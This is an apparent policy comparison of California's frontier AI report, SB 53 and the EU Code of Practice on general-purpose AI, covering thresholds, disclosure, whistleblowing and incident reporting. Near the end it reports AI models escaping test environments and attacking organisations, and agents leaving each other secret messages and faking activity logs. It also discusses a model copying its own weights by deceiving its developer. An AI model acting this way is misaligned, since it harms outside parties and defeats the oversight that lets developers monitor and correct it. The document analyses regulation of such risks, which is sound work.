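# California's frontier AI report and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models compared

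## What are the two documents, how binding are they, and whom do they cover?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both address how governments should oversee the companies that build the most capable AI models. The California report, published on 17 June 2025, is advice to the state's lawmakers. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary manual for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. In September 2025 California passed its own binding law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took up part of the report's advice.

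These texts all concern models that can perform many different tasks, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Act calls them general-purpose AI models, and the California report calls them foundation models. Frontier models are the most capable of them at a given time.

### The California report

The report grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's veto in September 2024 of SB 1047, a bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have put duties on developers, the companies that supply their computing power and auditors, and it included a "kill switch" provision for shutting a model down, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised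 models might be just as dangerous.

In the same month Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to prepare a report on what California should do instead. They and their colleagues posted a draft in March 2025 and received over 60 responses. Academia, business and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of these, and some respondents asked for harmonisation with the AI Act.

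Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so policy should draw on that knowledge, but outsiders need some way to check what developers claim. Part of the case for checking is historical. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and energy companies documented climate risks internally while misrepresenting them in public. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They propose public disclosure, whistleblower protection, third-party assessment and a system for reporting adverse events. Much of their argument is that these tools produce evidence, which lawmakers lack and would need to justify anything stricter.

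The California report is not binding. It argues neither for nor against any bill, and its contributors wrote in a personal capacity, so it does not commit their universities either.

The report also came out three weeks before the final Code, so its remarks on Europe concern the AI Act. Some people contributed to both documents. Anka Reuel of Stanford belonged to the report's writing and editing group and was a vice-chair for the drafting of the Code. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI held chairing roles on the Code and reviewed the report's March draft. The report's account of AI capabilities and risks also relies heavily on an international scientific report that Bengio led. Similarities between the Californian and European texts are therefore weaker evidence for their shared conclusions than they would be if unconnected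 groups had written them.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The European rules have three layers, two of which are law. Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk. The Act defines this as a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

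Under Article 55, providers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

The Code describes what an adequate evaluation or risk assessment looks like, which the Act leaves open. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which took eleven months and involved more than 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55. In *From Code to Compliance* (2025), Prović and Lisa Soder of the European think tank Interface call the Code technically voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act, and they expect it to face closer scrutiny.

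Most of the large developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Articles 53 and 55 still apply to Meta.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office, which supervises these providers, can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. The Commission can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor (2026). In extreme cases it can have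 a model taken off the market.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The enforcement powers took effect on schedule. The EU had been debating the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that this delay does not directly affect enforcement against providers of general-purpose models. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reports that the EU presented a 38-person enforcement team on 31 July. An official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office meant to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

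The AI Office sent general-purpose AI providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes a change of tone from the cooperative year before. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and said they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

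In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. It asked how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

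As of 6 December 2026, the matter had gone no further. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether a case would succeed. The Act exempts research, both episodes happened during testing, and lawyers dispute that the law applies to them, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Bloomberg's sources argue that the incidents could still amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The EU may also have too few staff to supervise general-purpose models. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030, about four times the size of the team presented in July.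 In November, Pour Demain and other groups warned in an open letter that the heaviest duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. The EU has used its power to request information but has not yet shown how it will act if the answers are unsatisfactory.

### SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both the vetoed bill and California's law, SB 53, which is much less demanding. SB 53 drops the kill switch requirement, and although legislators added a duty to hire outside auditors in July 2025, they removed it before the final vote. Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CSIS, this fits a pattern across the American states in which the most demanding bills fail and the ones that pass stay close to what the companies already do.

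SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer and has some basic duties. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

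California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. The European maximum of 3% of turnover would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The EU's €15 million floor on that maximum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, roughly the size below which California's civil penalties don't apply. A small company with a very capable model therefore risks a proportionally heavy fine in Europe but no civil penalty under SB 53.

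### Which models count

Bommasani and colleagues gave a whole chapter to the question of who should fall under a rule, and sorted the possible thresholds into four kinds:

- properties of the developer, such as its number of employees
- the cost of making the model, including the computing that went into training it
- properties of the model, such as its score on a test of hacking ability
- the model's impact, for instance how many people or businesses use it

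The California report starts from the principle that a threshold should match the purpose of the rule, but practical considerations can favour different thresholds. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model only once it exists and measure its impact only after release. Outsiders can repeat a test of a model's abilities, but may need access to the data centre to check a compute figure.

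Lawmakers keep choosing training compute as a threshold because it can be measured early and easily, but it is a poor measure of danger. It takes no account of how widely people use a model, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount of compute that a given ability requires. Developers have also shifted some computing from training to when the model answers questions, which a training threshold does not count. The California report concludes that training compute should never be the only criterion and that, if lawmakers use it at all, it works best as an inexpensive first filter to find models worth a closer look.

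The California report cites the AI Act approvingly on this point. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), but Annex XIII lets the Commission weigh other criteria: the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, test results, and reach in the EU market, including whether at least 10,000 registered business users have access to the model. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risk despite falling below the numerical thresholds. The panel now has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

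Prović and Soder report that the Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 providers at a time, while the EU's 10²⁵ threshold would have covered about 33 models in July 2025. One provider can have several models, so the mismatch is smaller than these figures suggest, but Prović and Soder still call the threshold a crude proxy.

SB 53 follows the report's advice only in part. It does not use compute alone, since the heavier duties also depend on revenue. But revenue is a generic property of the developer, and Bommasani and colleagues warned against relying on such properties, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. The same chapter does accept a revenue test where the aim is to spare start-ups. The law has no counterpart to Annex XIII. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, which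 would take effect only if the legislature enacted them.

A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is at three times the EU threshold. Its provider must notify the Commission, and Article 55 applies unless the provider can persuade the Commission that the model is an exception. In California the same model is at 30% of the threshold, so it is not a frontier model, however wealthy its developer is. It could become one later, because SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) or other material modification. If the developer used more than another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would exceed California's threshold.

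That method of counting matters for a December 2026 disclosure from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), states that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The figure would be of little use for judging whether the models meet SB 53's threshold if it left out reinforcement learning, but according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic clarified that it is included. If so, most of the year's Claude models fall below California's definition of a frontier model.

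"Most" leaves room for larger models, as a commenter on the same post observed, and a single model above the line is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. Anthropic would then have company-wide duties, but the duties tied to each new frontier model would not apply to most of its releases. It is also uncertain whether Anthropic's totals count the training of an earlier model when a new one builds on it, as SB 53 would. Even so, the report's warning about algorithmic efficiency has come true in about eighteen months, and for one of the companies the law was plainly meant to cover. Europe's lower threshold probably covers more of these models, though "less than 10²⁶" does not establish that they all exceed 10²⁵. For any that do not, the Commission can use Annex XIII instead.

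### Which risks count

The California report has no binding list of risks. It borrows three categories from Bengio's international report: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It uses "systemic risks" to mean the effects of widespread use, such as job losses or market concentration, and expressly excludes dangers that come from a model's capabilities alone. The AI Act uses the same term for dangers specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

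The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by combining a list of scenarios with a minimum amount of harm.

| | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Expert-level help in creating or releasing such a weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by human attackers | Attacks by the model without meaningful human oversight |
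| Loss of control | Humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | The model evading the control of its developer or user |
| Manipulation | Harmful manipulation of people | Not listed |
| Other crimes | No separate category | Acts without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them |
| Minimum harm | No fixed number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |

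The two lists overlap on weapons and loss of control, but only partly on cyberattacks. An attack in which a criminal uses a model as a tool and stays in charge falls within the Code's category but outside the wording of SB 53's. Only the Code lists manipulation. If someone used a model to deceive enough voters to change an election, this could not be a catastrophic risk in California, because nobody would die and no property would be damaged. In Europe, the provider would have had to consider that risk in advance. The Code also requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it lists, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

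### The analysts' thesis

CSIS compared nine frameworks, covering developments up to June 2026: six bills from American states, the Code's safety and security chapter, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and a framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators. It found that they agree on how to govern a model. All nine call for a safety framework, its publication at least in redacted form, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. They disagree on which companies, models, risks and amounts of harm to cover. In CSIS's reading, the EU's coverage is broader than any state law's in each of these areas except companies.

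The sample makes the agreement look somewhat stronger than it is, because two-thirds of it is American state bills, several of which follow the same pattern, and Anthropic wrote its proposal to influence such bills.

Interface's brief agrees with CSIS that the same basic instruments recur everywhere, although its phrase "convergent goals, divergent methods" suggests otherwise. Prović and Soder place the differences in the "how", by which they mean how detailed the instructions are, how the public took part in the drafting and, above all, whether anyone can enforce the result. The brief discloses that Prović works at the AI Office and that the Commission has the right to review what its staff publish, which is reason for some caution about the brief's favourable view of the Code. The brief also dates from July 2025, when the alternatives it considered were largely voluntary, and SB 53 has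 since narrowed that contrast.

Together, the two comparisons suggest that California and the EU share a method but differ in scope and force. The thresholds, lists of risks and fines clearly show the differences. The evidence for a shared method is weaker, because neither comparison compared the California report itself with the Code, and because a heading such as "transparency" can cover a public document in one place and a confidential filing with a regulator in another.

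## What would developers have to disclose, and to whom?

The California report's chapter on transparency starts from two questions: what developers should disclose, and to whom. In answer to the first, Bommasani and colleagues chose five areas where they saw good reasons for developers to reveal more:

- data acquisition: whether training data came from crawling the web, from licences or from paid workers
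- safety practices: which risks the developer sees in its model, what it does about them and how it justifies its decisions
- security practices: how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by outsiders or its own staff
- pre-deployment testing: what the developer and outside testers found before release, and how rigorous and independent the outside tests were
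- downstream impact: how people and businesses actually use the model

Bommasani and colleagues often prioritize disclosure to the public. Citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, and governments have limited resources for finding out. Bommasani and colleagues accept that in some cases only a government agency or a certified auditor should see the information. They also don't expect developers to supply all the information. A company that lets anyone download its model may not know how people use it, so they suggest that the platforms hosting such models publish usage figures.

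### How much developers disclose now

The report's evidence of secrecy comes from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on 100 indicators. The average score was 32% for the sources of training data, 47% for risks, 31% for measures to reduce those risks and 15% for downstream impact. Bommasani was also the Index's lead author, so the main measurement of secrecy and the proposed remedy come from the same person.

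*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, gave 13 companies an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

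The 17-point fall overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the Index, says on its web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that it added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%. But some of the decline is real. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

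Signatories of the Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies. This is poor evidence that the Code works, because Wan and colleagues finished scoring before October 2025, less than three months after the Code was published.

### The European duties

The EU's rules require developers to give different information to the AI Office, the firms that build on a model, and the public. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the documentation for the AI Office and those firms. Signatories fill in a standard form describing the model's architecture and size, its intended uses, how they trained it, where the data came from, and how much energy and computing they used. They must keep the form up to date and store it for at least ten years.

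The AI Office receives this documentation only if it asks. Firms that build on the model are entitled to the parts they need, normally within 14 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The Code encourages signatories to publish the documentation but does not require them to. The AI Act itself requires developers to publish a summary of the content used for training, even for open-source models.

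Providers of models with systemic risk must send the AI Office much more, without waiting for a request. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, a signatory gives the AI Office its complete safety framework within five business days of approving it internally. It must also submit its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version without delay.

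The Model Report has to contain:

- the results of all relevant evaluations, with an account of how the company ran and scored them
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safety and security measures in place, and the limitations of the safety measures
- any available reports by independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows
- a general description of how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months

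The random samples let officials judge a test for themselves instead of relying on the company's interpretation. The six-month outlook would interest competitors, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to what the AI Office receives. For its most capable models, a signatory must update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model counts as at least as safe as an accepted reference model.

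Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They do not have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that is at least as safe as the reference model.

A company could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full report. But if Bommasani and colleagues are right that outsiders often notice harms first, publication would usually help assess the risk, so the condition would excuse few companies from publishing. The Code doesn't specify which reading is correct, and the company initially decides whether it must publish.

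### What SB 53 makes developers publish

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

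A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

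Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not give any state office a specific right to request that version.

The legislature copied the report's list of key instruments of transparency almost word for word into SB 53's findings, but left out third-party evaluations. It also required disclosure mainly where companies were already most open. It acknowledged in the findings that the major developers had been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not always consistently or in enough detail. The law requires no disclosure about data acquisition or downstream impact, where the 2024 transparency scores were 32% and 15%.

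### Does California favour the public and Europe the regulator?

The table compares the rules with the report's five areas. For safety, security and testing, the European entries apply only to models with systemic risk.

| Area | AI Office | Public, under EU rules | Public, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Met: details of the data, on request | Partly met: summary of training content | Missing |
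| Safety practices | Met: full framework and Model Report | Partly met: summaries, if necessary | Met: framework, with redactions, and summaries of risk assessments |
| Security practices | Met: security goal and measures taken | Partly met: general description, if necessary | Partly met: general approach to protecting weights |
| Pre-deployment testing | Met: results, methods and samples | Partly met: general description of results, if necessary | Partly met: summaries of assessments and results |
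| Downstream impact | Partly met: monitoring after release, but no regular usage reports | Missing | Missing |

The two sides do differ in who receives safety information. If a company's tests showed that its new model gives substantial help with designing a biological weapon, the EU's AI Office would receive the scores, the test method and samples of the model's answers. The European public might get a general description. If SB 53 covers the model, Californians would be able to read a summary of the assessment and its result, possibly with redactions. California's officials would have only the information available to the public.

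The contrast is weaker for training data and for models that companies use internally. The EU requires public disclosure about training data and SB 53 does not, but a separate California law from 2024, AB 2013, requires public disclosure about the data behind generative AI. Large frontier developers in California must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They send these every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

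Europeans can also read the documents that SB 53 requires companies to publish on their websites. SB 53 therefore requires some of the publication that Measure 10.2 leaves optional, but only for models above its compute threshold. It requires no transparency report for the Claude models below that threshold. If those models pose systemic risk under the AI Act, publication of a safety summary depends on Measure 10.2's "if necessary" condition.

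### Objections to disclosure

Companies worry that disclosure will give away trade secrets and help attackers. Bommasani and colleagues reply that because the AI industry is immature, developers can still become more transparent with little or no harm to trade secrets or security. Developers can publish information that competitors already know and give sensitive commercial information to a government able to protect it. They can describe risks in general terms, but should report a specific vulnerability first to those who can fix it. Sharing is also cheaper because companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

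IBM's score of 95 supports this somewhat, since IBM discloses nearly everything on the Index's list and remains in business. But it sells mainly to other companies, and the Index finds that developers with such customers are consistently more open. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) that the Index scored, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from a very good one. That is a reason to make disclosure compulsory, but it doesn't show that disclosure would cost these companies little.

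Disclosure requirements also face a constitutional objection in the United States. The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak, and a duty to disclose can count as compelled speech. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, raised this objection in its comments on the March 2025 draft. It warned that courts generally apply their strictest review to compelled speech and had recently cast doubt on some of California's transparency rules.

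The final report added a passage on the problem and cited CDT's guide. It says that a disclosure rule is more likely to survive in court if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty is not unduly burdensome. A model's release date easily passes that test. A company's assessment of whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe involves much more judgement, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of it.

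Other critics think transparency achieves too little. They use the term "transparency washing" for disclosures that look responsible but change nothing. CDT warned that vague requirements invite this and use up political will that could have gone to better proposals. Bommasani and colleagues reply that publication lets journalists, researchers and civil society put pressure on companies, especially if governments plan in advance how they will use the information. The final report added that transparency works best when it is purposeful, actionable and focused on outcomes.

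CDT had asked for more specific changes than that, with mixed results:

- **Internal decisions.** CDT wanted developers to explain how they judge their safeguards and decide that a model is safe enough to release. The final report added a reference to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to describe their internal governance and how they review risks before deployment.
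- **Test methods.** CDT wanted enough scientific detail for independent experts to replicate a developer's tests. The final report did not adopt this standard, and SB 53 requires only summaries. The EU's Model Report comes much closer, but independent experts have no right to see it.
- **Regular updates.** CDT pointed out that many small changes to a model can add up to a large one without a major release. The final report doesn't list this among its changes. The Code's six-month updates address the problem directly, again for the AI Office and not the public.

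The report does not attribute its revisions to particular respondents, so CDT may not have been the only one to ask for them.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about problems that a company's published documents leave out, and the California report discusses how the law should protect those who speak up. It considers whether to protect contractors too, which would improve accountability but require companies to set up more reporting channels. Many existing protections cover only reports of illegal acts, but dangerous conduct may be legal. For example, a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. The report suggests that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of reports made in good faith, but it doesn't propose a specific rule.

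The AI Act relies on the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which covers contractors as well as employees but concerns breaches of EU law. Prović and Soder of Interface add that it probably would not protect staff outside the EU, such as those in the United States. This is a serious gap because most leading Western developers are American.

Prović and Soder also say that the Code's final text merely refers to the directive, after earlier drafts had included whistleblower provisions, but this slightly understates what remains. Measure 8.3 commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture", and one of its examples is not retaliating against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. The information must come from work done for the company, but the person need not be an employee and the conduct need not be illegal.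 On paper, that is a generous answer to both of the report's questions. But it is only one of several examples, and the measure gives a dismissed worker no right to sue.

The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* were also dissatisfied with existing whistleblower protections. In a statement accompanying the chapter in July 2025, they called for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers to contact the AI Office anonymously.

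SB 53 protects fewer people but gives them stronger rights. Its special protections apply to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most other staff. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if no law has been broken. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but the law does not mention journalists. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

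SB 53 also addresses the report's example of a company that ignores its own safety policy. The law now requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks, so any employee can report a violation under California's general whistleblower law.

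## What would have to be reported when a model causes harm?

Safety frameworks and Model Reports mostly cover risks that a developer foresees. To learn about unforeseen risks, Bommasani and colleagues recommend adverse event reporting, in which a government agency collects reports of harm and looks for patterns. They borrow the idea from other fields. NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents for the US aviation regulator, two health agencies collect reports of possible vaccine side effects, and the cybersecurity agency CISA collects reports of attacks and software flaws.

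### The California report's model

A government that sets up a reporting system has to decide which events to include, what information to ask for, who must report, and who receives the reports.

Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a tightly defined set of reportable harms. Some systems in other fields began with criteria so broad that trivial reports buried the important ones. The agency should then review the reports it receives and widen the criteria where it finds gaps. Legislators expanded California's data breach law in a similar way, amending it several times to cover more kinds of information. The report suggests lawmakers could let the agency widen the criteria itself.

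The amount of information reported should depend on how severe the event was, and confidentiality can encourage people to report. Developers would have to report, while users could do so voluntarily. CISA's portal already accepts both mandatory and voluntary reports.

The agency should pass reports to other agencies that know the field. A health regulator, for example, could judge a report about dangerous medical advice better than a general AI office could. It may also already have the legal power to act, so a new kind of harm does not always require a new AI law. If no agency has that power, the reports would show that it is missing.

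The report identifies three difficulties:

- **Definition.** The criteria have to cover risks that nobody has foreseen without becoming too broad to be useful.
- **Capacity.** Someone has to read and investigate the reports. Estimates for CISA's mandatory cyber-incident reports run to billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits are probably far greater.
- **Under-reporting.** Compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with vaccine reactions. Incentives such as limited immunity from penalties can help, but companies also need the means to notice an event in the first place.

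Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by doing enough verifiable testing before release and publishing a summary. This would encourage testing, but it fits poorly with the rest of the chapter, since adverse event reporting is meant to catch what testing missed. Neither SB 53 nor the Code's rules on incidents include such an exemption.

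### The European duty

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets specific deadlines, which signatories must meet except in exceptional circumstances.

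| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which can be indirect. The company must also report if it has good reason to suspect that its model was a cause.

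In its first report, the company gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of the model's role. It also describes what it is doing in response and what it recommends the authorities do. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed.

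The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies don't have to report near misses separately, but they include them in the report of an actual incident if their monitoring has found a pattern probably connected to it. A company therefore need not file a report when its model nearly causes a disaster. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues mention near misses among the events that monitoring in other fields brings to light.

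The Code also addresses under-reporting. Signatories recognise that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though this does not protect them from fines. They must look for incidents in police reports, the news, social media and research papers, and tell users and other businesses about any direct reporting channels.

The European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents from September 2025, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025*, covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the duty in Article 55.

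### SB 53's rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage
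- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit such behaviour

Frontier developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

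SB 53 requires much less information than the Code. The form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Developers can amend a report later but don't have to, and SB 53 does not require an analysis of the cause.

Members of the public can also report incidents, as the California report recommended. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. It can share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, in line with the California report's advice on sharing. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office must give the legislature and governor an annual summary of anonymised, combined information.

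### If someone steals the weights

Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that hackers have copied the weights of its most capable model. Both regimes cover the model, and nobody has been hurt.

SB 53 requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion, their theft is not a catastrophe under the law, because the harm must come from something the model itself does, such as carrying out a cyberattack. A report might be required if the model had copied its own weights by deceiving its developer.

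A signatory of the Code would have to send the AI Office a first report by 6 March. The AI Act itself is less clear about whether the theft must be reported. Its definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), lists the same harms as the Code except for cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails where the two conflict. A company could therefore argue that the theft was not legally a serious incident, and the Commission could reply that losing the weights was serious harm to property. The argument would matter most for a company like Meta, which has not signed the Code.

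Suppose the thieves then use the model to attack a hospital, a patient dies, and the company learns of this on 20 March. The theft has resulted in a death, so the company must report it in California by 4 April. The Code's deadline for reporting the death is 30 March. By then the AI Office should have known about the theft for more than three weeks. If the attack also seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the Code's deadline would be 22 March.

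California's 24-hour rule, its fastest deadline, would apply on 20 March if more patients were in imminent danger. It would not have applied before the first injury, however dangerous the thieves were, because the rule covers only critical safety incidents, and the theft of model weights counts as one only after someone has been hurt.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July tested both sets of rules. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded that SB 53 arguably did not require a report of the breach. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require kinds of actual harm that had not occurred. The fourth requires deception that demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe. It was unclear whether the models had hidden what they were doing, and harder still to show that the episode demonstrated such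 a risk. New York and Illinois define reportable incidents the same way.

A state official told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to establish than when Arnold and Llerena wrote, but they do not settle whether catastrophic risk had increased. The Office of Emergency Services has since told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

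OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act, but that future ones may not be.

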